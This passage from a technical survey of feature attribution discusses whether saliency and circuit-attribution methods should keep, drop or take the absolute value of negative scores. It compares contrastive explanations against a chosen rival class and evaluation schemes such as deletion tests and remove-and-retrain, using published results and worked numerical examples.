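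Colour images require a similar decision at every pixel, where the gradients for red, green and blue must be combined into one value. Suppose they are +2, −1 and −1. Their sum is 0, so brightening all three channels equally has no effect on the output, but adding red while removing green and blue has a strong effect. The sum misses this effect. The largest absolute value among the channels, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used, is 2, and the sum of the absolute values is 4. If a network recognises objects by hue, a map of summed gradients could show values near zero on those objects.

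### Tests on image classifiers

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, identify three interpretations of negative gradients in earlier work. Some researchers discard negative gradients because they believe these come from inactive neurons or other classes and carry no information about the target class. Others, including Smilkov and colleagues, think the meaning depends on the data. Still others think negative gradients also mark the features of the target class, and that their size matters more than their direction.

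Huang and Liu adopt the third interpretation. Their method averages the absolute gradients over noisy copies of an image, then reduces the scores of pixels whose gradients vary little from copy to copy. They tested it on 3,976 photographs of objects from ImageNet-S, 3,000 pictures of skin lesions and 5,432 pictures of places. They used a different network for each set and only images that the network classified with over 90 per cent confidence.

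Without the adjustment for variance, their method differs from SmoothGrad mainly in taking absolute values before averaging. The table compares the two on insertion, which reveals the highest-scoring pixels first on a blank image (higher is better), and deletion, which removes those pixels first (lower is better).

| Images | Insertion, signed average | Insertion, absolute average | Deletion, signed average | Deletion, absolute average |
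|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.605 | 0.684 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| Skin lesions | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.490 | 0.451 |
| Places | 0.474 | 0.515 | 0.148 | 0.182 |

Taking absolute values improved insertion scores on all three datasets but worsened deletion scores on objects and places. Adjusting for variance made little difference to either score, but it raised the result on a measure Huang and Liu designed themselves, from 0.309 to 0.438 on objects. That measure rewards maps that concentrate their scores in a small area. The adjustment directly concentrates the scores, so the gain is weak evidence that the map describes the network better.

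Their more informative experiment changed how five existing methods treat negative gradients. Using negative gradients alone lowered insertion scores by only about 2 per cent on each of the three sets of images, which is hard to explain if negative gradients have nothing to do with the target class. But maps made from positive gradients alone beat absolute maps on the deletion test for all three sets, while absolute maps did better on insertion. The experiment supports the claim that negative gradients often fall on relevant pixels, but not the stronger claim that a map should always include them.

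### Sensitivity maps and coherence maps

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares signed and unsigned scores within a path method. The method moves from a black image to the actual image in small steps. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels, giving pixel $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient and $\tau$ controls how far the largest gradients dominate. Squaring removes the sign of the gradient. The signed version multiplies $w_i$ by that sign before adding up the steps.

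In an example with two pixels and two steps, each step raises the output by 1. Pixel A has a share of 0.6 at both steps, and its gradient is positive both times. Pixel B has a share of 0.4 at both, but its gradient is positive at one step and negative at the other. The unsigned version gives A a score of 1.2 and B 0.8. The signed version also gives A 1.2, but B gets 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

The paper calls the unsigned result a sensitivity map because it adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The signed result is a coherence map, since a pixel scores highly only if its gradient keeps the same sign. Final scores in the unsigned map can still be negative, because when the output falls during a step, every pixel receives a negative amount for that step, including pixels with positive gradients.

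The signed maps overlapped substantially more with the object. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap), they scored between 0.18 and 0.25 across six networks, while the unsigned maps scored between 0.11 and 0.16. But the unsigned maps did better on every network at insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better. On ViT-Base, an image classifier built from transformer layers, the unsigned map scored 0.69 on insertion and 0.49 on deletion, and the signed map scored 0.41 and 0.75.

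According to the paper, an object usually affects the output in a consistent direction along the path, while the background pushes it one way and then the other. The background's contributions cancel, which clears it from the map and improves the overlap. Cancellation also removes some pixels that the network responds to, which insertion and deletion tests can detect. The signed map is less stable because a tiny change in the image can flip the sign of a gradient close to zero, which abruptly flips the sign of the weight.

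Huang and Liu assume nearly the opposite about sign changes. They treat a gradient that swings between positive and negative as evidence that a pixel is important, and reduce the scores of pixels whose gradients stay steady. Their results on overlap also conflict with the other study's. Taking absolute values before averaging reduced one measure of mismatch with the object's outline from 0.331 to 0.246, although another measure became slightly worse. One study averages over noisy copies of the finished image and the other over a path that starts from black, so a pixel could change sign often in one and rarely in the other. Neither result shows that changing signs generally indicate noise or importance.

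### Known answers in logical data

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph a network needs. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) instead used data for which the needed inputs are known. They trained networks to evaluate logical formulas built from AND, OR and XOR, and added inputs that had no effect on the result. For example, showing that an AND is true requires all of its inputs, while showing that an OR is true requires only one true input.

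They then tried three ways of handling negative scores from 14 attribution methods: leaving them unchanged, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. For each method, they kept the option that gave the fewest errors, counting an error when at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

| Best treatment | Methods |
|---|---|
| Absolute value | Integrated gradients, deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM |
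| Negative scores set to zero | One form of LRP, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, feature permutation |
| Scores left as they are | Three other forms of LRP, attention, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP-IQ |

Absolute values were best for only three of the methods, but one of these, integrated gradients, made the fewest errors of any method. It still ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one in about a quarter of cases. The seven methods in the last row are weaker evidence for keeping the sign than they seem, because attention weights and Grad-CAM maps usually contain no negative values.

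Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are closely related, since both compare an input with a baseline and divide up the change in output, but integrated gradients did best with absolute values and DeepLIFT with a cutoff at zero. The best treatment seems to depend on how a method produces its negative scores, so it can't be inferred from what negative evidence means in general. Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the treatments using this one type of error, and a different measure might have led to different choices.

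### Ranking the parts of a language model

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same choice when they look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. One standard task is to complete a sentence about John giving something to Mary with "Mary" and not "John". The network's components pass signals to one another along connections called edges. An attribution method scores each edge, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. To test the circuit, the researcher replaces the signals on all other edges with signals from a contrasting input.

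Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, found that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help the model do the task. Others wanted every part with a strong effect, including those that get in the way. The benchmark measures faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

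where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct answer and the contrasting answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges, then use two summaries:

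$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges. A high CPR means the circuits do the task well. A low CMD means they behave like the full network, including its mistakes.

The benchmark's software ranks edges by signed score for one summary, CPR, and by absolute score for the other, CMD, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Comparing the two results therefore means comparing different circuits, even when the edge scores are the same.

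A small example shows why the two rankings suit different aims. Suppose a network has three edges that add +4, −3 and +2 to the preference for the right answer, for a total of 3. Choosing two edges by signed score gives a circuit with +4 and +2, whose faithfulness is 6/3 = 2. Choosing them by absolute score gives a circuit with +4 and −3, whose faithfulness is 1/3. The signed circuit is better at the task, but the absolute circuit's faithfulness is closer to the full network's value of 1. In practice, signed circuits can score far above 1. On the name task, the signed circuits that Nikankin and colleagues used as their starting point in Gemma-2, a language model from Google, had a CPR of 5.6, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, they preferred the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model did.

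However, absolute ranking doesn't always get closer to the full network. Suppose the edges add −4, +3, +2 and +2, so the total is again 3. A one-edge circuit chosen by absolute ranking contains the −4 and favours the wrong answer, while one chosen by signed ranking contains the +3 and matches the full network exactly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because a method that correctly finds a strong negative component will include it because of its size, which worsens the circuit's score.

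Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise, filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute score. With a better procedure for assembling the circuit, this improved CMD on four of six combinations of model and task, mostly by small amounts. The best share varied from case to case, so they had to tune it. They also found that 9.1 per cent of edges in GPT-2 on the name task had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, so the sign from a single sample is unreliable for those edges.

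### Printing the sign beside the ranking

The obvious objection to magnitude is that it merges support with opposition, as it did with "superb" and "dull" in the review "superb acting, dull plot". Supporters can reply that nothing prevents them from printing the sign next to the rank:

| Rank | Word | Size | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 2.0 | + |
| 2 | dull | 1.6 | − |
| 3 | acting | 0.3 | + |
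| 4 | plot | 0.2 | − |

The reply works for a single prediction, because the table keeps all the information in the signed scores and changes only their order. For a whole dataset, the researcher can report the mean absolute score and the share of cases with a positive score. In the loan example, these would be 2 points and 50 per cent.

It works less well when a method discards the sign before adding anything up, because there is then no sign left to print. Sobol indices have this problem. They come from the statistical study of physical and economic models, and they measure how much of the variation in an output is due to each input. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied them to image classifiers by dimming random combinations of regions in a picture and recording the output. They used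 nearly 4,000 runs of the network for each explanation. Their score for region $i$ is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid \text{all regions except } i)\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other region is held fixed, so it includes effects that region $i$ has only in combination with others. For the linear function $3x_1 - 2x_2$, with independent inputs of equal variance, the scores are 9/13 and 4/13. Changing the minus sign to a plus would not change either score.

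Fel and colleagues considered the missing direction a weakness and took it from a separate calculation. They covered each region of the original picture once and multiplied its Sobol score by the sign of the resulting change:

$$S^{\Delta}_{T_i} = S_{T_i} \times \text{sign}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the picture with region $i$ covered. A region gets a plus if covering it lowers the output. They compared the two versions by checking how often the highest-scoring point fell on the right object, and by deleting high-scoring pixels or words.

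| Test | Model | Better | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing, Pascal VOC photographs | VGG16 | Higher | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| Pointing, Pascal VOC photographs | ResNet50 | Higher | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| Pointing, COCO photographs | VGG16 | Higher | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Pointing, COCO photographs | ResNet50 | Higher | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| Pixel deletion, ImageNet | ResNet50V2 | Lower | 0.121 | 0.145 |
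| Word deletion, film reviews | BERT | Lower | 0.662 | 0.598 |
| Word deletion, film reviews | LSTM | Lower | 0.523 | 0.461 |

Fel and colleagues found that the unsigned version also did better at pixel deletion on the three other networks they tested. They recommend the signed version for pictures with several labelled objects, as in Pascal VOC and COCO, and the unsigned version for pictures with a single label. Covering a dog may change the score for "bicycle" a lot, so an unsigned map for "bicycle" can highlight the dog. ImageNet pictures mostly contain one object, so the sign is less useful there for telling objects apart.

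The result for ResNet50 on Pascal VOC goes against this advice, and the gains on COCO are small. The number of labels may not be the deciding factor, since the sign helped both models on film reviews, which have only one label each. It probably helped because reviews often contain evidence for and against the verdict. Leave-one-out, which Fel and colleagues call occlusion, did better than either Sobol version, scoring 0.531 for BERT and 0.440 for the LSTM.

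A sign from one calculation may also conflict with a magnitude from another. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat from either ear, so that $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and both ears are fully visible in the original picture ($x_1 = x_2 = 1$). Dimming the ears in random combinations changes the output, so both get positive Sobol scores. Covering either ear alone in the original picture changes nothing, because the other is enough, so both signs are zero. Multiplying the scores by these signs removes both ears from the explanation.

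## The case for reading the sign against a named alternative

The same feature can count for a class when a classifier compares it with one alternative and against it when the alternative is different. Long ears make a photograph look more like a donkey than a horse, but more like a rabbit than a donkey. Researchers who hold the third view keep the sign, but they think a positive score for the ears means little until the reader knows which class "donkey" is being compared with.

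The idea comes from research on how people explain events. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes the fact (what happened) from the foil (the alternative the questioner has in mind). Thirst explains why Elmo drank water instead of nothing, but not why he drank water instead of tea. A dislike of tea explains only the second.

For classifiers, the argument also has a mathematical basis, because softmax ignores any change that all the logits share.

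### A shift that changes every logit and no prediction

Suppose we add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

so the probabilities stay the same for every input. The attributions don't. The table shows a classifier with one feature and three classes, before and after we add $5x$ to each logit.

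| | Class A | Class B | Class C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | $-2x$ | $-4x$ | $0$ | $2x$ | $-2x$ |
| After adding $5x$ | $3x$ | $x$ | $5x$ | $2x$ | $-2x$ |

The gradient of A's logit goes from −2 to +3, so the feature seems to count against A in one model and for A in the other, although both models make the same predictions with the same confidence. The differences between logits don't change, and in both models the feature favours A over B by 2 and C over A by 2.

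Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), make this argument for linear models and use it as a basic check on explanations of classifiers. Training does little to remove the ambiguity. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so both sets of logits above have the same loss. In the last layer, plain gradient descent's updates sum to zero across the classes, so the average of the class weights stays at its random starting value unless something else changes it, such as weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero).

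Someone who asks why a network chose class A usually wants to know about the choice between classes, and the sign of a logit score of −2 alone doesn't show which class the feature favours. A defender of plain logit scores can reply that a trained network has one particular set of logits, and that the −2 accurately describes the feature's effect on one of them, but this doesn't explain the choice.

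### From logits to probabilities

We can see what the probability depends on by taking its logarithm, which turns the softmax fraction into a difference:

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to feature $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The last term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by each class's current probability. Increasing a feature therefore raises a class's probability when it raises that class's logit faster than this average. A shift shared by all the logits adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. The gradient of $p_c$ is the same expression multiplied by $p_c$, so it always has the same sign.

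In the three-class example, the gradient of A's logit is −2 everywhere, but the gradient of its log probability changes sign:

| $x$ | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $p_C$ | Average logit gradient | Gradient of $\log p_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 | −3.70 | +1.70 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | −0.30 | −1.70 |

At $x = -1$, the main alternative to A is B, and raising $x$ makes A more likely relative to B. At $x = 1$, the main alternative is C, and raising $x$ makes A less likely relative to C. An attribution score for A's probability therefore compares A with a mixture of alternatives that varies from one input to the next. This variation also complicates the sign of interactions between features.

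### Two classes

With only two classes, there is only one possible alternative, so a reader can interpret the sign of a score by knowing which class counts as positive. A two-class model can have a single logit $z$, with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the positive class. The logit for the other class is then $-z$, so its attribution scores are the negatives of the first class's scores. In the review "superb acting, dull plot", the score of −1.6 for "dull" on the positive class is a score of +1.6 on the negative class.

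Some two-class models have two logits, and their probabilities depend only on the difference $z_1 - z_2$. The sign of an attribution for one logit alone therefore doesn't show which class the feature favors. Increasing a feature whose gradients are 3 and 1 raises both logits, but it raises the probability of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, the difference between the two sets of weights in such a model is equivalent to the single set in a one-logit model. They consider single-output scores adequate for regression, which has no rival classes, though a reader can still compare a predicted price with a reference value.

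### Contrastive attribution for images

Contrastive attribution applies the same reasoning to many classes by explaining a difference between outputs. For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the score for a difference is the difference between the scores:

$$R_i(z_t - z_f) = R_i(z_t) - R_i(z_f)$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $f$ is the foil. Since $z_t - z_f = \log(p_t/p_f)$, a complete method divides the change in the log probability ratio among the features. The foil's score has to be subtracted from the target's before taking any absolute value. If a feature scores −2 for the target and −4 for the foil, the difference is +2, but the difference between the absolute values is −2, which reverses the conclusion.

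*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows why researchers wanted a contrastive method. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced nearly the same map for both classes, each covering both animals. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". The contrastive maps always differed between classes, but they didn't always make sense to a person. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to make the same kind of comparison without altering the image.

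Wang and Wang compare three ways to choose the alternative. Max contrast subtracts the score for the highest-scoring other class. Mean contrast subtracts the average score of all the other classes. Their own weighted contrast gives likely classes more weight:

$$R_i^{\text{weighted}} = R_i(z_t) - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s R_i(z_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

For gradients, the weighted contrast equals the gradient of $\log\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, the log odds of the target against all other classes. The gradient of the probability is this gradient times $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is positive, so both gradients give every feature the same sign and rank. A user can therefore get a weighted contrast with one backward pass by explaining the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so popular software often explains a logit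 even when the original method explained the probability.

The equivalence depends on using the slope at the input. Integrated gradients of the probability can have the opposite sign from the weighted contrast, because the class probabilities change along the path. Suppose the logits are $2x$, $3x$ and $-2x$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 0.5. The first class's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.359, so its integrated gradients score is positive. But at the input, the second class is the more probable alternative and its logit rises faster than the first's, so the weighted contrast is negative.

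Wang and Wang tested the signs on a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "albatross" 0.221. They made a Grad-CAM map for "albatross" and blurred the regions of the photograph where the map's values were negative. If those regions were evidence against "albatross", blurring them should have raised its probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they instead blurred the negative regions of a weighted contrastive map, the probability of "albatross" rose to 0.835.

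They repeated this test on five datasets of similar-looking categories, using images where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. The table shows results for 200 bird species. Each number is the average probability of a class, considering only the top two classes, after blurring everything except the regions with positive or negative scores.

| Class explained | Unaltered image | Positive regions kept, ordinary | Positive regions kept, weighted | Negative regions kept, ordinary | Negative regions kept, weighted |
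|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Runner-up | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |

In ordinary Grad-CAM maps, regions marked as counting against the runner-up class supported it slightly better than regions marked as counting for it, so the signs were useless for that class. The weighted signs clearly separated the regions that supported the runner-up from those that counted against it.

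In a second experiment, Wang and Wang used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks, and moved every pixel by at most 0.001 in the direction of its score's sign. The weighted scores raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than the ordinary, mean or max scores did. A higher logit did not reliably bring higher accuracy. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when every pixel moves by the same small amount, following the signs of a function's gradient raises that function most steeply. Scores for the probability were therefore almost certain to raise it the most. A reproducibility review of *Why Not Other Classes?* (2025) also calls the advantage obvious, since all the results depend on class probability. It notes the lack of large comparisons with other contrastive methods but accepts the explanation that many of those methods look for a change to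 the image that would produce another class.

The choice of contrast visibly changed the maps of the bird images. Mean contrast gave almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang attribute this to positive and negative scores cancelling among the other 199 classes. Weight decay could have the same effect, since it pulls the average class weights towards zero and leaves little to subtract. Max contrast gave exactly opposite maps for the top two classes and no information about the third. In one picture, the bird's head supported the third class, shiny cowbird, more than the first, groove-billed ani, and only the weighted map showed this.

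### Keeping only the pixels where a class wins

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, compare classes pixel by pixel instead of subtracting scores. They split the predicted class's gradients into positive and negative maps. They also define an active map, which keeps a pixel only if its gradient is higher for the predicted class than for every other class, and an inactive map, which keeps a pixel only if its gradient is lowest for that class. If the predicted class is "cat", a pixel with a gradient of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" appears in the positive map but not in the active one.

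They ran a deletion test with black pixels and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for two ten-class datasets (lower is better).

| Dataset and network | Absolute | Positive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, basic network | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, basic network | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
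| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ConvNeXt | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Keeping the sign improved every result, but comparing the classes did not improve any of them further. In a parallel test that replaced pixels with white, the negative map beat the inactive one on four networks, tied on one and lost on one. This counts against the contrastive view, because the test measures whether the network changes its choice of class, and a comparison between classes should help with that.

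Llorente and colleagues suspect that replacing pixels with pure black or white is too extreme a change. The active map's strictness may also contribute. It drops a pixel that favours "cat" over its closest rival if an implausible class such as "ship" has an even higher gradient there. The curves stopped falling after about half the pixels because the rest had scores of zero. The map is also only partly contrastive, because adding the same function to every logit changes the scores of the selected pixels, though not which pixels are selected.

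### Differences between words in language models

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a predicted word can have tens of thousands of alternatives. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also fit, so its high score doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" instead.

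Yin and Neubig explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two words instead:

$$S_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(q_t - q_f\big)$$

The list of numbers $x_i$ represents input word $i$, and $q_t$ and $q_f$ are the outputs for the target word and the foil. For the target "barking", the input word "dog" favours the target when the foil is "crying", and "stop" favours it when the foil is "walking". If the outputs are logits, the difference $q_t - q_f$ depends only on the ratio between the two words' probabilities, not on the probabilities of other words in the vocabulary.

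They tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A simple rule identifies the word that decides the choice, here "teenagers". Across 12 types of pair, contrastive scores generally matched the deciding words better than ordinary scores did, both for GPT-2 and for a similar model, GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores did not always beat random scores. The advantage of contrastive scores was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

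The test favors contrastive methods, because only they are given the wrong word as well as the right one. Ordinary scores reflect everything that makes "themselves" likely, including the need for a pronoun. But the comparison shows that naming a foil can isolate the evidence for one decision. Yin and Neubig also asked people to guess which of two words GPT-2 considered more likely, and found that contrastive explanations significantly improved the guesses.

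Researchers who trace circuits inside language models also have to choose a target. For the circuits in the sentence about John and Mary, the target was the difference between the logits of two names. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a method from the AI company Anthropic, draws a graph whose signed edges connect a model's internal features to its most probable next tokens. The graph includes enough of these tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten tokens.

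*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies their algorithm to the Qwen-3 models, defines the target for each token as its unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. The model uses a token's unembedding vector to compute its logit, so this subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary and removes any shift that all the logits share. A positive edge therefore means that a feature raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

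An edge measured against the average logit doesn't compare a word with any particular rival. Suppose a feature for "Texas" raises the logit of "Austin" by 3, that of "Dallas" by 4 and the average logit by 0. Both words get positive edges, so neither edge alone explains why the model chose "Austin" over "Dallas". The edges are linear, so a researcher can subtract the "Austin" edge from the "Dallas" edge and find that the feature raises the logit of "Dallas" by 1 more.

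*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs, scores neurons by their effect on the sum of the top few logits. This target isn't contrastive, so adding the same amount to every logit changes it. A neuron that raises the top token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's by 3 gets a score of zero, even though it may determine which token ranks higher. Since the method keeps only neurons whose scores exceed a threshold, it could discard that neuron.

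### Which alternative?

The contrastive view also has a difficulty, because different alternatives can give the same feature different signs. Suppose a four-class classifier is given a photograph of a wolf, and the feature is the amount of snow in the background.

| Class | Probability | Gradient of the logit with respect to snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.40 | +2 |
| Husky | 0.30 | +3 |
| Cat | 0.25 | −1 |
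| Polar bear | 0.05 | +6 |

The sign of snow for "wolf" then depends on the comparison:

| Alternative | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does snow raise the wolf logit? | +2 |
| Runner-up (husky) | Does snow favour wolf over husky? | −1 |
| Mean of all classes | Does snow raise the wolf logit more than the average logit? | −0.5 |
| Probability-weighted mean | Does snow make wolf more probable? | +0.25 |

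All four answers are correct. More snow makes "wolf" slightly more probable because "wolf" gains more from "cat" than it loses to "husky" and "polar bear". For someone who wants to know why the network didn't choose "husky", snow is still evidence against "wolf".

The mean of all classes is the hardest alternative to justify, because it depends on classes that nobody is considering. Adding classes for "teapot" and "toaster", each with a probability near zero and a gradient of −3, would raise the mean-based score from −0.5 to +1.33 but hardly change the probability-weighted score. Subtracting the mean over a language model's vocabulary has the same weakness, since most tokens are implausible in any given sentence.

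Comparing with the runner-up makes the question clearer, but the runner-up can change abruptly. "Cat" is only 0.05 behind "husky", so a small change to the photograph could put "cat" in second place, and the score would jump from −1 to +3. A user with a specific rival in mind can avoid this by naming it. The alternative can also be a set of examples. *DiffCAM Data Driven Saliency Maps by Capturing Feature Differences* (2025) compares an image with a chosen reference group, which may contain examples from all the other classes, from one class, or from the image's own class.

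Any contrast also removes evidence common to the alternatives. The logits for "albatross" and "fulmar" both depend on the bird, so much of that dependence cancels when we subtract one from the other. Wang and Wang accept this limitation and recommend choosing case by case between scores for the logit, which they find better at locating the object, and scores for the probability, which they find better at showing what separates the classes. The difference between two seabirds is a poor way to audit whether the network relies on the bird or on the sea behind it, because the map could be nearly blank over the bird's body.

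## What negative scores contain in a classifier

A part of a photograph with a negative score may be evidence against the class, may belong to both the class and one of its rivals, or may have no connection with the label. Researchers disagree about which is most common, and so about whether an explanation loses anything by leaving out negative scores.

### Methods without negative scores

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of coarse maps, each recording where the network detected some pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each map by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to it, add the weighted maps, and set every negative value in the sum to zero. They reason that negative regions probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without the cutoff, the combined map sometimes covered more than the chosen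 class and located it less well.

This is a reason to hide negative regions from someone looking for the cat, but it doesn't mean those regions contain nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues use them for a second kind of explanation, reversing the sign of the gradients to map the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. However, negative Grad-CAM values are not always evidence for a rival class. In Wang and Wang's albatross photograph, blurring the negative regions made "albatross" less probable.

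Deep Taylor decomposition rules out negative scores from the start. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, require the score $R_p$ of each pixel $p$ to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x), \qquad R_p(x) \ge 0$$

The output $f(x)$ must also be non-negative, with zero meaning that the object is absent. The two conditions then guarantee a blank map when there is no object, whereas signed scores could fill the map with positive and negative values that cancel. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition assumes a model without contradictory evidence.

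If the assumption is wrong, the positive scores are distorted too. In the review "superb acting, dull plot", "superb" contributed +2.0 to a total of +0.5. If the scores must be non-negative and sum to that total, "superb" can receive at most 0.5. A method with both conditions therefore understates the evidence for the class as well as hiding the evidence against it.

### Remove and retrain

Evidence about negative scores came from a dispute over deletion tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier may do badly on these tests simply because it has never seen such damaged images. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent.

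An alternative is remove and retrain (ROAR). The researcher scores every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. If the scores identified the informative pixels, this network should do worse than one trained on images with pixels removed at random.

Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 ways of scoring pixels on three sets of photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both score many noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues credited the way these methods combine their estimates, but squares and variances also discard the sign. Ordinary SmoothGrad,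 which keeps the sign, did worse than a single estimate.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and took the results at face value. It concluded that integrated gradients is poor at highlighting the features that contribute most, even though it satisfies axioms such as completeness. Grad-CAM, which has no negative scores, was among the best methods in the comparison.

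### How leftover pixels reveal the label

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) argues that ROAR underrates signed methods because of the order in which it removes pixels. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most strongly negative ones are still there after 90 per cent of the pixels have gone. In one of the paper's MNIST examples, the pixels left over from a 7 form a 1. A new network can learn to recognise such leftovers, and its high accuracy then counts against the attribution method. The paper calls this the sign issue.

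They attribute it to features that two classes share. In their terms, $S_2$ is secondary evidence for class $y$ if

$$I(S_1; y) > I(S_2; y) \gg 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S_2; y^*) > I(S_2; y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a class. $S_1$ is the primary evidence for $y$, and $y^*$ is a rival class. The shared feature is informative about both classes, but it can get a negative score for $y$ because it favours the rival more.

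Suppose there are ten classes with 1,000 images each, and a curved stroke appears in 500 images of class $y$, 900 images of class $y^*$ and no other images. An image with the stroke belongs to $y$ about 36 per cent of the time. If the stroke scores positively in the $y^*$ images and negatively in the $y$ images, ROAR removes it from the 900 and leaves it in the 500. Every image that still has the stroke then belongs to $y$, and the stroke's information about $y$ rises from about 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

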